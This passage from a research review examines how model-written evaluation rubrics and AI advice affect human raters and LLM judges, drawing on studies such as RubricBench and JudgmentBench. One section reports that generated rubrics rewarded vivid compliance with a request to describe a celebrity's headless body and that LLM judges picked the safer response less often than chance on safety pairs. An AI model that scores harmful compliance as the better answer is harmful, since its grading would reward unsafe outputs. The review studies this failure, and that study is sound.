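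| Switches when the model is wrong (10 cases) | 6 | 10 |
| Switch fraction | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Relative AI reliance | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.40 | 0 |
| Net gain in right answers | 9 | 1 |

A and B have the same switch fraction, but the model helped A far more than B, who gave up every right answer that the model contradicted.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to judging people by hindsight in this way. If the model is usually right and nothing in a case hints at an error, following it is reasonable even when it turns out to be wrong. They compare people's decisions with the best anyone could make from the available information, and split the shortfall into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases.

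Suppose the information was enough to settle all 30 cases. A perfect rater would switch 20 times and gain 20 right answers, 11 more than A did. A rater who had to switch 21 times, as A did, but chose the best cases would gain 19. So one of A's 11 lost answers is reliance loss, and the other ten are discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalyzed an experiment that used questions from a law school admission test. People followed the AI somewhat too often, but this hurt their performance much less than following it on the wrong questions. If raters treat rubrics the same way, telling them to be more skeptical will help less than teaching them to spot a faulty criterion.

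### When does help outweigh harm?

Raters who work with a rubric from the start have no first answer to compare, but researchers can compare them with a separate group who work without it. Let p be the share of cases in which the advice is sound. Assisted raters have accuracy a_r on those cases and a_w on the unsound ones, so their overall accuracy is p·a_r + (1 − p)·a_w. Unassisted raters have accuracy b_r and b_w on the same two sets of cases, which gives p·b_r + (1 − p)·b_w overall. Subtracting the second total from the first gives:

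net effect = p(a_r − b_r) + (1 − p)(a_w − b_w)

Suppose unassisted raters are right 75% of the time, both on items where the advice is sound and on items where it isn't. Assisted raters are right 90% of the time when the advice is sound and 45% when it isn't. Sound advice then raises accuracy by 15 points, and unsound advice lowers it by 30. If p is the share of advice that is sound, the two effects cancel when 0.15p = 0.30(1 − p), which gives p = 2/3. Overall accuracy rises by 10.5 points if 90% of the advice is sound and falls by 7.5 points if half of it is.

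The two baselines, b_r and b_w, can differ in practice, because a model may go wrong on the same cases that people find hard. Shaw and Nave avoided this by choosing at random which chatbot answers would be wrong. People without the chatbot got 45.8% of the questions right. Those with access got 71.0% right when it was accurate and 31.5% when it wasn't, a gain of 25.2 points and a loss of 14.3. By the formula, access would raise average accuracy if the chatbot were right more than 36% of the time. That threshold is low partly because the questions were designed to draw wrong answers, so people had less accuracy to lose. It would probably be higher for skilled raters on familiar work.

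Even a real gain in accuracy can come from more copying. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI that was right on 75% of them. One group saw only the AI's overall verdict. Another also saw its separate verdicts from the photos and from the specifications, with explanations. The second group followed right advice more often (77.4%, compared with 67.8%) and overrode wrong advice less often (35.4%, compared with 43.8%), although the second difference is less certain. Weighted by how often the AI was right and wrong, these differences give a net gain of 0.75 × 9.6 − 0.25 × 8.4 = 5.1 points, which matches the rise in accuracy from 61.8% to 66.9%.

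These people did better because they followed the AI more, not because they got better at noticing its errors. They would have scored 75% if they had copied it every time. The separate verdicts made a difference only when they agreed with each other, and the researchers had picked the cars so that this agreement did not indicate whether the AI was right. A column of passed criteria under an LLM judge's overall verdict might persuade raters in the same way, though nobody in this experiment used a rubric.

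Average accuracy can be the wrong target for a developer who wants a human check on a model, because the check is meant to catch the model's mistakes. In the example above, where 90% of the advice is sound, assisted raters are right 85.5% of the time overall and unassisted raters only 75%. But on the 10% of cases where the model is wrong, assisted raters are right 45% of the time instead of 75%.

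### An experiment on criteria alone

To test whether criteria alone pull raters toward a model's view, researchers would have to hide scores, points and verdicts from raters. They could then randomly assign raters to five groups that judge the same responses. One group would get no criteria, one would write its own before seeing the responses, one would get criteria written by human experts, one would get criteria written by a model, and one would get the model's criteria with one deliberate flaw added.

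All the raters give an overall verdict. The researchers tell them they may depart from the list, because otherwise the experiment would mostly measure compliance. A panel of experts who have seen none of the lists supplies the reference verdicts, much as three car experts did for Mishra and colleagues without seeing the AI's advice. Experts forget criteria too, so the panel members should first write down their criteria separately and then pool them.

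| Comparison | What it identifies |
|---|---|
| Own list and no list | The effect of setting out criteria before judging |
| Human list and own list | The effect of getting criteria from someone else |
| Model list and human list | The effect of the model's particular choice of criteria |
| Model list and no list | The overall effect of giving raters the model's list |
| Flawed and intact model list | The effect of the flaw |
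| Flawed model list and no list | Whether raters would have done better on their own |

Suppose the flaw is a missing criterion for rest breaks, and the panel rejects every tour without them. Raters reject 85% of these tours when they use the intact list, 60% when they have no list and 40% when they use the flawed list. Omitting the criterion therefore lowers the rejection rate by 45 percentage points. Of that drop, 25 points come from losing the reminder, because raters without any list would have missed those cases too. The other 20 points come from over-reliance, since the flawed list led raters to approve tours they would have rejected on their own. If raters with the flawed list had also rejected 60%, the list would have failed to help but done no harm.

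In the example, the flawed list is "sound advice" only for a tour that includes rest breaks. So p depends on the responses as well as the list, and the same rubric could pass a test on good responses and fail it on bad ones.

The researchers could also have the model judge every response with its own list and hide those verdicts from the raters. If raters with the model's list match its verdicts more often than other raters do, the researchers should look at the cases where the panel thinks the model is wrong. If matches rise in those cases, the list is spreading the model's errors, but if they rise only where the panel agrees with the model, the list is helping.

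For a fair comparison, raters without a list should get as much time with the prompt as those who write one. The human and model lists should have similar numbers of rows, or splitting criteria into more rows could explain the difference between them. The researchers should also hide who wrote each list, since Bailey and colleagues found that the description of an adviser changes how much weight people give the advice. A further version could swap the authors' names on the lists to measure that effect separately.

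The experiment would also have to be large. Mishra and colleagues had 60 people in each group judge 16 cars each, and could reliably detect only differences of about six points or more between two groups. Accuracy varied a lot between cars but hardly at all between people. If rating tasks are similar, the researchers would need many prompts, each with its own lists, because the results for one prompt might only reflect the quirks of one list.

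### When there is no right answer

The net effect formula works only when verdicts can be judged right or wrong. Raees and Papangelis note that most work on reliance involves tasks with fixed answers, but the output of generative AI often has no fixed answer to be checked against. Sometimes a quality score can replace a right answer. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) counts ignoring advice as a mistake only if following it would have improved the person's score.

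People may disagree even about scores for humor, tone or moral acceptability. Suggestions may also sway raters more on these judgments. Bailey and colleagues found that people gave advice more weight on subjective or uncertain questions than on objective ones, when the adviser was described neutrally.

Researchers can check for steering without knowing the correct answers by comparing how often assisted raters agree with unassisted ones and how often unassisted raters agree among themselves. In *Analysis of Automatic Annotation Suggestions for Hard Discourse-Level Tasks in Expert Domains* (2019), annotators with suggestions agreed more with one another, but they agreed with unassisted annotators about as well as unassisted annotators did among themselves. This is reassuring, because suggestions that pulled annotators far from normal human judgment should have lowered their agreement with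 the unassisted group. But the check is weak when unassisted raters barely agree to begin with. If they choose between two labels by tossing a coin, a rater who copies random suggestions will agree with them 50% of the time, exactly as often as they agree with one another.

A blind panel is still useful for recording how much people differ without a list. If a third of the panel prefers one joke but only 5% of raters given a model's list do, the list has suppressed a view that people otherwise hold. Planted flaws can also work, since a criterion can be plainly wrong even when the verdict is debatable. An example is a rubric that requires a joke at a funeral to insult the widow.

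Researchers can also randomly assign each rater one of two defensible lists of criteria, where one might emphasize originality and the other kindness. If the two groups prefer different jokes, the lists caused the difference, although this doesn't show which group chose better. The researchers could then show everyone both lists and ask again. If the groups converge, each list had probably led raters to overlook some considerations. If they still differ, the list that raters saw first is still influencing them.

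## What do model-written criteria emphasise and leave out?

A model's list of criteria can pull raters away from human standards only if it differs from the list people would have written. Several 2026 studies compare the two. Models usually cover what a request explicitly asks for. They more often leave out specialist knowledge and the possibility that the best response is a question or a refusal.

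### Experts, lay users and models

*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) compared criteria written by experts, lay users and language models in nutrition and mathematics teaching. For each subject, the researchers recruited five experts (dietitians or teachers) and five lay users who had once gone to such an expert for help. Participants saw three prompts and wrote criteria for a good answer to each. In one prompt, someone managing their blood sugar asked whether a cinnamon cereal was a good breakfast. Participants then read three chatbot answers to each prompt and revised their criteria. Five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did the same two tasks.

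The experts' criteria drew on facts that weren't in the prompt. One dietitian wanted the answer to recommend cereals with less than 20% of the daily value for added sugar and at least 10% for fiber and protein. Lay users cared more about whether they could use the answer, and asked for plain language, headings and affordable food. The models wrote what Szymanski and colleagues call procedural checks, which stayed close to the prompt. For a question about losing weight, one model required the answer to advise against harmful or unsustainable diets. A dietitian named the diets to exclude, such as the ketogenic diet. A rater using the model's criterion would know to look for a warning about harmful diets, but would still have to know which diets are harmful.

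The table gives the average number of criteria on selected themes that each person or model wrote before seeing any answers.

| Theme | Experts | Lay users | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nutrition: dietary information | 5.0 | 5.4 | 10.0 |
| Nutrition: follow-up questions to the user | 2.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Nutrition: visual format | 0 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| Mathematics: correct concepts and procedures | 1.4 | 0.4 | 7.8 |
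| Mathematics: questions to the student | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |

The models wrote over five times as many criteria about mathematical correctness as the teachers did, though the teachers surely care about correctness too and may have taken it for granted. Criteria that the models omitted entirely are more telling. Dietitians wanted the chatbot to ask about a person's eating history, preferences and state of mind, but no model wrote a criterion of that kind.

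The comparison wasn't quite even, because interviewers asked people what specific information an answer should include, while the models got a short instruction to write one-sentence statements that a judge could mark true or false. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, and nobody tested whether any group's criteria led to better scores. The experts also disagreed with each other. One teacher said an explanation of the quadratic formula should not describe what the discriminant does, and another wanted its implications included.

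### After reading the answers

Both people and models changed their criteria after reading the answers, but in different ways. Experts and lay users added criteria about what the answers lacked or got wrong. For example, after one answer recommended the paleo diet and carb cycling, a dietitian added a criterion to rule them out. The models mostly wrote criteria that described what the answers already contained, and none ruled out those diets.

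Some of the new criteria contradicted each other. For example, when a student asked for hints on an equation without the answer, a teacher wanted the response to stop after one step, while GPT-4o's criterion called for a breakdown of the next steps.

Even so, the lists became more alike overall. All three groups added criteria based on features they had seen in the answers, such as a clear layout or a worked example. Dietitians who had begun with clinical standards started asking for bulleted lists and encouragement. One dietitian had required from the start that answers point out the cereal's high sugar content, but one model added this criterion only after reading an answer that did so.

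This convergence is weak evidence that the models had learned what experts value, because everyone got the same criteria from reading the answers. If all three answers had left out the same important fact, reading them would have done little to help a model list it. A developer who compares human and model criteria only after both have seen the outputs will therefore tend to underestimate how much they differ.

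### When the request is the problem

For RubricBench, Zhang and colleagues collected 1,147 pairs of responses in which people had already chosen the better one. Two annotators independently wrote a rubric from each prompt, without seeing the responses. A senior reviewer then merged the two rubrics, keeping only the criteria on which the annotators agreed. Most of the final rubrics had four to six yes/no checks.

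In one case, a user asked for a detailed description of a real celebrity's headless body. The human-written rubric required a brief, respectful refusal. The model-written rubric required vivid sensory detail and every action in the requested story, so only a response that complied would pass.

Two other cases are less disturbing but follow the same pattern. A user wanted code that would translate database queries between systems in "all the cases", which isn't realistic. The human rubric required the response to say so and handle a stated subset. The model's rubric made "all the cases" a requirement and added specific software tools the user hadn't mentioned. Another user asked what the savings would be on 120,000 over 30 years, without giving an interest rate. The human rubric required the response to ask for the rate, whereas the model's rubric checked the arithmetic on an assumed one.

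In all three cases the model treated the request as a specification and wrote criteria to check whether the response fulfilled it. The models' nutrition criteria fit this pattern, since they left out follow-up questions. The human rubric is open to dispute in places, because some users would prefer a calculation with a clearly stated 3% assumption to another question, but the refusal is harder to dispute.

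The safety problem appears in the overall results as well as in the striking cases chosen as examples. On the safety pairs, LLM judges with generated rubrics picked the better response only 25% to 39% of the time, which is worse than chance. With human rubrics, they picked it 89% to 95% of the time. Two judges without any rubric scored about 33%, so the generated rubrics seem to have reproduced a weakness the judges already had. Many human raters would not share that weakness, and such a rubric could make their judgments worse.

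### The 27-point gap

Zhang and colleagues also had LLM judges choose between the two responses in each pair with no rubric, with a rubric they had generated themselves, and with the human one. The table shows, for five of the seven judges, how often each picked the response that people preferred.

| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
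| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

Most judges scored about 27 points higher with human rubrics than with their own, and all scored at least 22 points higher. Human raters also did much worse with generated rubrics in a small follow-up test. The judges lacked the right criteria, and longer or more numerous lists didn't help. Gemini-3-Flash stayed at about 57% however many rubrics it generated, up to 32 per prompt, but reached 75% with two criteria drawn at random from the human rubric.

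The gap is probably smaller on ordinary prompts, because Zhang and colleagues chose difficult pairs. They kept a pair if the prompt made several demands at once, if the worse response looked better (for example because it was longer or sounded more confident), or if judge models made reasoning errors about it.

On these pairs, a judge's own rubric was at least better than none, but generated rubrics can also lower accuracy. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which simple generated rubrics reduced GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench, another set of response pairs, from 55.6% to 42.9%.

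### How much do the lists overlap?

To compare the lists themselves, Zhang and colleagues used two measures:

rubric recall = human criteria matched by at least one model criterion / all human criteria

hallucination rate = model criteria that match no human criterion / all model criteria

Suppose people write five criteria for the Lisbon walking tour and a model writes ten. If three of the model's criteria each match a different human one, recall is 3/5, or 60%, and the hallucination rate is 7/10, or 70%. Across five ways of generating rubrics, recall ranged from 26% to 54% and the hallucination rate from 54% to 76%. The method with the highest recall started from broad criteria that people had chosen.

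"Hallucination" is a harsh name for a criterion that people didn't write. The hallucination rate also depends on how many criteria the model writes, and three of the five methods averaged more than 13 per prompt. If a list of 13 contained one match for each of five human criteria, its recall would be perfect, yet the other 8 criteria, or 62%, would count as hallucinated. When Zhang and colleagues had another model rate how necessary each criterion was, it gave the lowest rating to 18% of model-written criteria and 10% of human-written ones. Most of the unmatched criteria are therefore probably relevant, even if people wouldn't have put them first.

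The share of criteria that match also depends on how a match is defined. Zhang and colleagues counted two criteria as a match only if they would accept and reject practically the same responses. Dhole compared a model's rubrics with physicians' on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. When the threshold for a match was 0.1, 9% of the model's criteria had no match, and when it was 0.2, 56% had none.

Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, compared model-written rubrics with physicians' rubrics without relying on their wording. They took GPT-5.6-Terra's answers to 105 health questions and had the model edit each one to satisfy every criterion in a generated rubric. They then checked how many of the physicians' criteria the edited answers met that the originals had failed. If the two rubrics covered the same things, the edits should have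 fixed most of those failures. With rubrics by Opus-5, they fixed a net 11%. With rubrics by two other recent models, the improvement wasn't clearly above zero.

Making answers worse had a much larger effect. When GPT-5.6-Terra edited its answers to fail the generated criteria, the answers also stopped meeting 55% to 70% of the physicians' criteria they had met before. This suggests that the lists overlap mainly on what a good answer already gets right. A rater checking a strong model needs help with what its answers still lack, and the generated rubrics had little in common with the physicians' on those gaps. This interpretation is tentative because a badly damaged answer will fail many criteria on any sensible list, and because Skalnes and colleagues didn't find the same contrast with answers from Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.20.

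### Do different models write different lists?

Different models can leave out different criteria, so a second model's list may cover some of what the first one missed. In *Learning to Judge*, Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026) had five models write general criteria for four kinds of text, including casual dialogue and summaries of biomedical papers. For dialogue, GPT-4o and Llama both listed coherence, relevance and engagement. GPT-4o also listed creativity, depth, politeness and humor, while Llama also listed fluency and contextual understanding.

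Between 60% and 100% of each model's distinct criteria for dialogue matched human ones, a much higher share than in RubricBench. But almost anyone would include a label as broad as "coherence", and models and people can agree on such labels while disagreeing about what a good answer to a particular question requires.

Siro and colleagues also tested whether the models applied these criteria consistently. Each model scored texts with and without seeing examples of scored texts. Its two sets of scores typically agreed in about 70% of cases when it used its own rubric and about 74% when it used a human one, so the models weren't noticeably more consistent with criteria they had written themselves.

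Next, all the models scored the same texts with one model's rubric. They agreed fairly well on dialogue, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.73 to 0.81 on Llama's criteria and 0.39 to 0.78 on GPT-4o's. On biomedical summaries, alpha ranged from −0.11 to 0.18, which is close to chance. Chen and colleagues take such results as evidence against generating a rubric with one model and using it with others. But the models agreed almost as poorly on biomedical summaries with human rubrics, where alpha never exceeded 0.26, so the subject matter was probably a bigger obstacle than who wrote the rubric.

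### How good are the human rubrics?

Most of these comparisons treat the human rubric as correct, though it often has faults of its own. Dhole prints two rubrics for a question from someone in labor at a rural health post without a surgery unit. The physicians' rubric covers specific emergencies, for example by rewarding advice to raise the hips if the umbilical cord comes out first. The rubric by Qwen3-14B, a small model, is more generic, and its five negative criteria mistakenly deduct points for good behavior, such as not downplaying the urgency. These penalties total 17 points, as do the rewards for the other five criteria, so an answer that did everything right would score zero.

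A low match with a physicians' rubric is not always due to an error by the model. One such rubric gives 7 points for saying that light pressure may help in prolonged labor, but takes away 10 for recommending light abdominal pressure to stimulate contractions. Skalnes and colleagues found that physicians' rubrics gave higher scores to answers written by physicians than to deliberately poor ones only about 60% of the time.

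The most favorable result for generated rubrics comes from *Rubricon*. Training a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, with these rubrics raised its score on physicians' criteria by 20.5% for questions it hadn't trained on. The rubrics must have captured much of what physicians value. Perhaps they helped more than in the editing experiment because a small model still has to learn basic things that GPT-5.6-Terra already gets right. The experiment doesn't show that generated rubrics equal human ones, since it had no comparison model trained on the physicians' rubrics, and the rubric generator had seen an example answer by a physician. When the same eight models' answers were ranked using generated and expert rubrics, the rankings correlated only moderately, at 0.39 to 0.52 across four benchmarks.

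*Rubric Spans are Label Representations* (2026) reports that replacing human rubrics with generated ones did not consistently preserve a model's performance at grading short student answers. In one dataset, the human rubric was based on the number and variety of scientific questions a student asked, while the generated rubric emphasized depth of understanding and particular biological concepts. Those are reasonable things to reward, but the model had no information about the purpose of the exercise.

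Some of the difference between model-written and physician-written criteria comes from information the model lacks, and developers can supply part of it. When Dhole showed the model physicians' rubrics for 20 similar questions, it missed 41% of the physicians' criteria, down from 56%. Raters who use the resulting list are guided by the physicians' priorities as well as the model's.

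## Do people judge differently when they score with a model-written rubric?

Model-written criteria differ from human-written ones, but two very different rubrics can still favor the same response. To learn whether raters reach different verdicts, researchers have to give people both kinds of rubric and compare their choices. Zhang and colleagues did this on a small scale in an appendix to their RubricBench paper.

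### Two raters and a hundred pairs

They drew 100 response pairs at random from the benchmark and recruited two raters with experience in evaluating language systems. Working independently, the raters chose the better response under two conditions, one with the human-written rubrics and one with rubrics Gemini had generated. Gemini judged under the same two conditions. A choice counted as correct if it matched the benchmark's human preference.

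| Who judged | With human-written rubrics | With Gemini's rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 92% | 61% |
| Gemini | 83% | 54% |

Guessing would give 50%. With Gemini's rubrics, the raters lost 31 points and ended up only 7 points above Gemini itself.

If each figure is based on 100 independent verdicts, the 95% interval runs from about 85% to 96% for the human-written rubrics and from 51% to 70% for Gemini's. The drop between them is then roughly 20 to 42 points, too large to be explained by which pairs happened to be sampled. The raters' 7-point lead over Gemini has a margin of error of about 14 points, so it may be due to chance. These intervals also ignore differences between people, and two raters are too few to show how a third would have behaved.

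A RubricBench question about savings over 30 years shows that the choice of rubric can reverse a verdict. One response asks for the missing interest rate, and the other assumes 3%. The first wins under the human-written rubric, but the second wins under the model-written one because that rubric requires a number.

### The missing baseline

The study had no condition without a rubric, so the 31-point difference between the two kinds of rubric could mean that the human-written ones helped, that Gemini's did harm, or both. The table shows how the interpretation changes under three invented baselines.

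| If raters without a rubric scored | Effect of the human-written rubrics | Effect of Gemini's rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | +32 points | +1 point |
| 75% | +17 points | −14 points |
| 90% | +2 points | −29 points |

On the full benchmark, Gemini-3-Flash was right 56% of the time with no rubric and 58% with a rubric it wrote itself, which is similar to the top row. People might be right much more often without a rubric, since the correct answers are human preferences. But Zhang and colleagues chose hard pairs, often ones in which the worse response looked better, which can fool people too. On ordinary pairs the drop would probably be smaller.

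The human-written rubrics also had the advantage of being edited. After merging the two annotators' drafts, the team removed overlapping or contradictory items and tested the rubrics on other responses. The paper describes no such editing for Gemini's rubrics. The experiment therefore compares edited human rubrics with apparently unedited ones from a model, so the 61% should mainly concern developers who send generated rubrics to raters without reading them first.

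### Obedience, anchoring or an empty rubric?

Zhang and colleagues also allowed the raters to use only the rubric they were given. A rater who rejected the response that asked for the interest rate may have come to agree with the rubric or may have just followed it, and we can't tell which from the data.

Part of the drop may also come from rubrics that don't separate the two responses. In one example from the paper, both answers to a question about hydration met every item on a human-written rubric, so the LLM judge chose between them using a criterion that wasn't in the rubric. A human rater in that position has to guess or do the same.

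Raters who followed Gemini's rubrics could score 61% in at least two ways. The rubrics might favor the right response in 61 of 100 pairs and the wrong one in 39. Or they might favor the right response in 50 pairs, the wrong one in 28 and neither in 22, in which case raters who guessed on the ties would still score 61% on average. Misleading criteria need to be corrected, while ties require additional criteria that distinguish the responses. Publishing which response the rubric favored in each pair would show how common each problem was.

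Raters' preference for a rubric doesn't show whether it changes their scores. In *FinAutoRubric* (2026), which generates rubrics for financial research under expert guidance, three analysts compared the generated rubrics with expert-written ones without knowing which was which. For each question they picked the rubric they would rather grade with, and all three significantly preferred the generated rubrics. Expert guidance may well have closed part of the gap that RubricBench found. But the comparison didn't test whether the analysts would have given different scores with the generated rubrics. Their objections also partly reflected taste. Two analysts mostly favored the expert rubrics where the generated ones also scored inputs and intermediate steps, while the third favored the expert rubrics only where they, rather than the generated ones, scored every step.

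### Higher scores, same ranking

Asking raters to choose between two responses can't show whether a rubric makes them more lenient, because they have to pick one however lenient they are. *PanCanBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about pancreatic cancer, compared the scores of 22 models under AI-generated and human-curated rubrics. The average score was 17.9 points higher with the AI-generated rubrics, and the top model, Grok-4, reached 95.2%. But 18 of the 22 models moved by at most one place in the ranking.

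This study compared rubrics and did not experiment on raters, but it shows why the purpose of a rating matters. Using the generated rubrics to find out which of two models is better might do little harm, but they could badly mislead a developer who wants to know whether a model is good enough for patients. The ranking of average scores can also stay stable while many verdicts on single answers change, and RubricBench tests those verdicts.

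### Lawyers with and without a rubric

Some effects of model-written rubrics on raters may be effects of rubrics in general. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared rubric scoring with comparative judgment, in which raters pick the better of two pieces of work. Its rubrics came from legal experts, so a model's odd choice of criteria can't explain the results.

The raters were 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience. The 30 tasks came from a private collection owned by Harvey, a legal AI company, and included revising an indemnification clause and planning questions for jurors. Claude Opus 4.6 did each task at three levels of quality, prompted to be "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" in depth of analysis, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgment and nuance. The researchers generated 50 versions at each level so that the result would not depend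 on one unusually good or bad draft.

Each lawyer alternated between the two methods and never used both on the same task. On a rubric task, the lawyer scored one output from each level. On a comparison task, the lawyer chose a winner in each of the three possible pairs. In total, the lawyers gave 1,539 rubric scores and made 1,530 choices.

| Measure | Rubric scores | Choices between pairs |
|---|---|---|
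| Rank correlation with the intended order, averaged over tasks | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Individual comparisons that matched the intended order | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Median time per evaluation | 4.73 minutes | 1.92 minutes |

The correlations make the difference look larger than it is for any one lawyer. To calculate them, Yang and colleagues first pooled all the lawyers' judgments on a task and then compared the resulting order of the three levels with the intended one. Pooling turns a modest individual tendency into a near-certain group result. There were about 17 choices for each pair of levels on each task. If 17 people are each right 66.9% of the time and judge independently, their majority is right about 93% of the time. If each is right 54.2% of the time, the majority is right only about 64% of the time. (The researchers averaged the rubric scores instead of taking a vote, so this is only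 an illustration.)

The correlations are therefore the relevant figures for a developer with a large panel. For a developer with a single rater per item, the relevant figure is the 12.7-point gap in the second row of the table. Adding raters won't correct for a rubric that rewards the wrong things, because their average will follow the rubric's order more closely as the panel grows.

### How much of the advantage was length?

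In 99.3% of the pairs, the output with the higher intended quality was also the longer one. The lawyers clearly didn't simply pick the longer output, or they would have scored far above 66.9%, but length could still have influenced them.

To test this, Yang and colleagues brought back 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 pairs again. They kept the excellent output in each pair but had Claude rewrite the weaker one, making it longer than the excellent one by about as much as it had been shorter. The lawyers chose the excellent output 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3% before the rewrite.

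If being longer helps an output as much as being shorter hurts it, length accounts for half of the drop, or (70.3 − 43.7)/2 = 13.3 points. The excellent output originally led chance by 20.3 points, so length accounts for about 66% of that lead, though the true share could be anywhere from about 43% to 94%. With length balanced, the lawyers would have chosen the excellent output 57% of the time.

That is not far above the 54.2% for rubric scores, though the two figures come from different sets of pairs, and nobody rescored the rewritten outputs with a rubric. The length effect may not all be bias, since a longer memo may cover more exceptions, and a model given a larger word count may write a better memo. Still, the lawyers may have chosen faster partly because they used length as a shortcut.

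The intended order is also questionable, because it reflects only what the prompt requested. A lawyer with over 30 years' experience thought the differences were realistic, and GPT-5.4 preferred "excellent" to "good" outputs 69 times out of 100. But pairwise choices matched the intended order only 55.7% of the time among lawyers with 20 or more years in practice, and 74.6% of the time among those with three years or less. The less experienced group was very small, but the most senior lawyers may have cared less about what the prompts varied.

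### Why the rubric scores separated the work so poorly

The lawyers' scores were spread across the whole range, so the rubrics weren't too easy, but the individual criteria often failed to distinguish better work from worse. When Yang and colleagues compared outputs of different quality on the same criterion, about three quarters of the comparisons were ties. Even between excellent and intermediate work, the excellent output earned more points in 14.1% of comparisons and fewer in 10.5%. With a rubric like this, two memos that mention the right clauses can get the same score even if one explains them much better.

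The researchers also found that 67 of the 84 items in five of the rubrics corresponded to one of the six qualities in the prompt, but most of those 67 concerned completeness. Completeness is easier to turn into a checklist than judgment or nuance.

Penalties were a further problem when GPT-5.4 scored the same outputs. As quality rose, its average positive points increased from 9.4 to 9.9 to 10.3, but its deductions also grew, from 1.9 to 2.3 to 3.0. The net scores were 7.5, 7.6 and 7.3, so the excellent work ranked last. This may be because longer answers contain more to find fault with. Removing the deductions made little difference to the lawyers' results.

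The lawyers with a rubric scored outputs separately, while the others saw two side by side, so the experiment changed both the rubric and how outputs were presented. RubricBench covers one of the two combinations the experiment left out, because its raters had a rubric and saw two responses.

| | One response at a time | Two responses side by side |
|---|---|---|
| With a rubric | *JudgmentBench* | RubricBench |
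| Without a rubric | Neither study | *JudgmentBench* |

The 92% accuracy in RubricBench suggests that people can use a rubric well when choosing between two responses. The two studies' accuracy figures aren't comparable, though, because the tasks and the standards of correctness differ. Yang and colleagues suggest using rubrics to inform comparative judgments rather than to produce scores. To find out whether the rubric or the separate scoring caused their result, researchers would need to have the same raters score the same work separately and compare it, both with and without a rubric.

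### Whole judgments and judgments in parts

Other data confirm that people can rank work differently when they score it in parts. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) compared existing human scores for three sets of student essays. One group of raters gave each essay a single overall score, and another scored separate aspects such as organization and word choice. Agreement was measured with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two sets of scores rank everything the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. Tau was 0.59, 0.66 and 0.68 for the three sets. If there were no ties, 0.59 would mean that both groups put about 80% of essay pairs in the same order.

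The two sets of essay scores came from different people, whose instructions conflicted in places. One group scored conventions, for example, while the other group was told to ignore them. A second dataset avoids both problems. The same experts rated how well language models had followed instructions, once on a scale from 1 to 5 and once by answering yes or no for each part of the instruction. Tau between the 1-to-5 ratings and the share of yes answers was only 0.53. The share of yes answers gives every part equal weight, which the experts presumably didn't do when they gave an overall score.

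*When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026) shows how much a comparison can depend on a rubric's mix of criteria. On a Korean writing rubric with 16 criteria, essays by language models outscored students' essays by 18.35 points in total. The models' essays earned more for formal features and organization. The students' essays had the highest or joint-highest average on natural phrasing and both creativity criteria, but readers agreed poorly on those three. A developer who dropped criteria with low agreement would therefore remove the criteria on which the students did best, making the models' lead look even more convincing.

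### Agreement can rise while the people stay the same

Developers often revise a rubric until an LLM judge's scores match human ones. Huynh and colleagues tested several such revisions with GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. They added context and sample essays, and requested a score for each criterion separately. With GPT-4o, these changes raised agreement with human scores for word choice in one set of essays from 0.44 to 0.55. But on the same criterion, Llama's agreement was lower with the fully revised prompt (0.51) than with separate requests alone (0.55).

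Only the models saw the revised rubrics. The human scores came from existing datasets, so the study didn't test whether a revised rubric would sway people. It does show that agreement between people and an LLM judge can shift considerably without any change in human judgment. A developer who gives the revised rubric to both and sees agreement rise can't tell from the increase alone whether the people or the judge changed their scoring.

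The risk is greater when disagreement with a model determines which items get rewritten. *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* measured agreement on each question of a checklist for appraising research papers, then tested whether targeted revisions improved agreement. Disagreement can help identify ambiguous wording, but it can also arise because a question requires expertise the model lacks. Rewriting such a question until the model can answer it would make the checklist worse.

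The order and grouping of questions also mattered. On the instruction-following data, GPT-4o's agreement with people was 0.17 when it answered all the yes/no questions together, leaning heavily toward yes, and 0.46 when it answered them separately. A single overall rating agreed more closely with people, at 0.54. Huynh and colleagues suspect confirmation bias, where an early impression influences later answers. People may show the same bias when they work through a rubric, but this experiment didn't test that.

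*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) offers a method that could be tried on people. Given only a criterion's text, without the response, a simple predictor forecast LLM judges' verdicts better than chance. This alone doesn't prove bias, since some criteria are harder to meet and even a perfect judge would mark them unmet more often. A better test would reword a criterion without changing its meaning, give each version to different human raters, and check whether their verdicts on the same responses differ.

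### Consistent scores and preset criteria

Teachers argued about rubrics long before AI developers did. In their survey of this literature, Yang and colleagues cite Jonsson and Svingby's *The Use of Scoring Rubrics* (2007) for the main argument in favor, that rubrics make scoring transparent and consistent by limiting raters to the same few dimensions. For the main objection, they cite Sadler's *Indeterminacy in the Use of Preset Criteria for Assessment and Grading* (2009), among other works. The objection is that criteria fixed in advance can miss qualities their author didn't foresee, especially ones that experienced judges recognize but find hard to list.

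Both positions can be true, because limiting what raters look at can produce both effects. In the few cases where several lawyers happened to score the same output with a rubric, their agreement was moderate (0.442). But the pooled rubric scores hardly tracked the intended quality, so the lawyers were mostly agreeing about something else.

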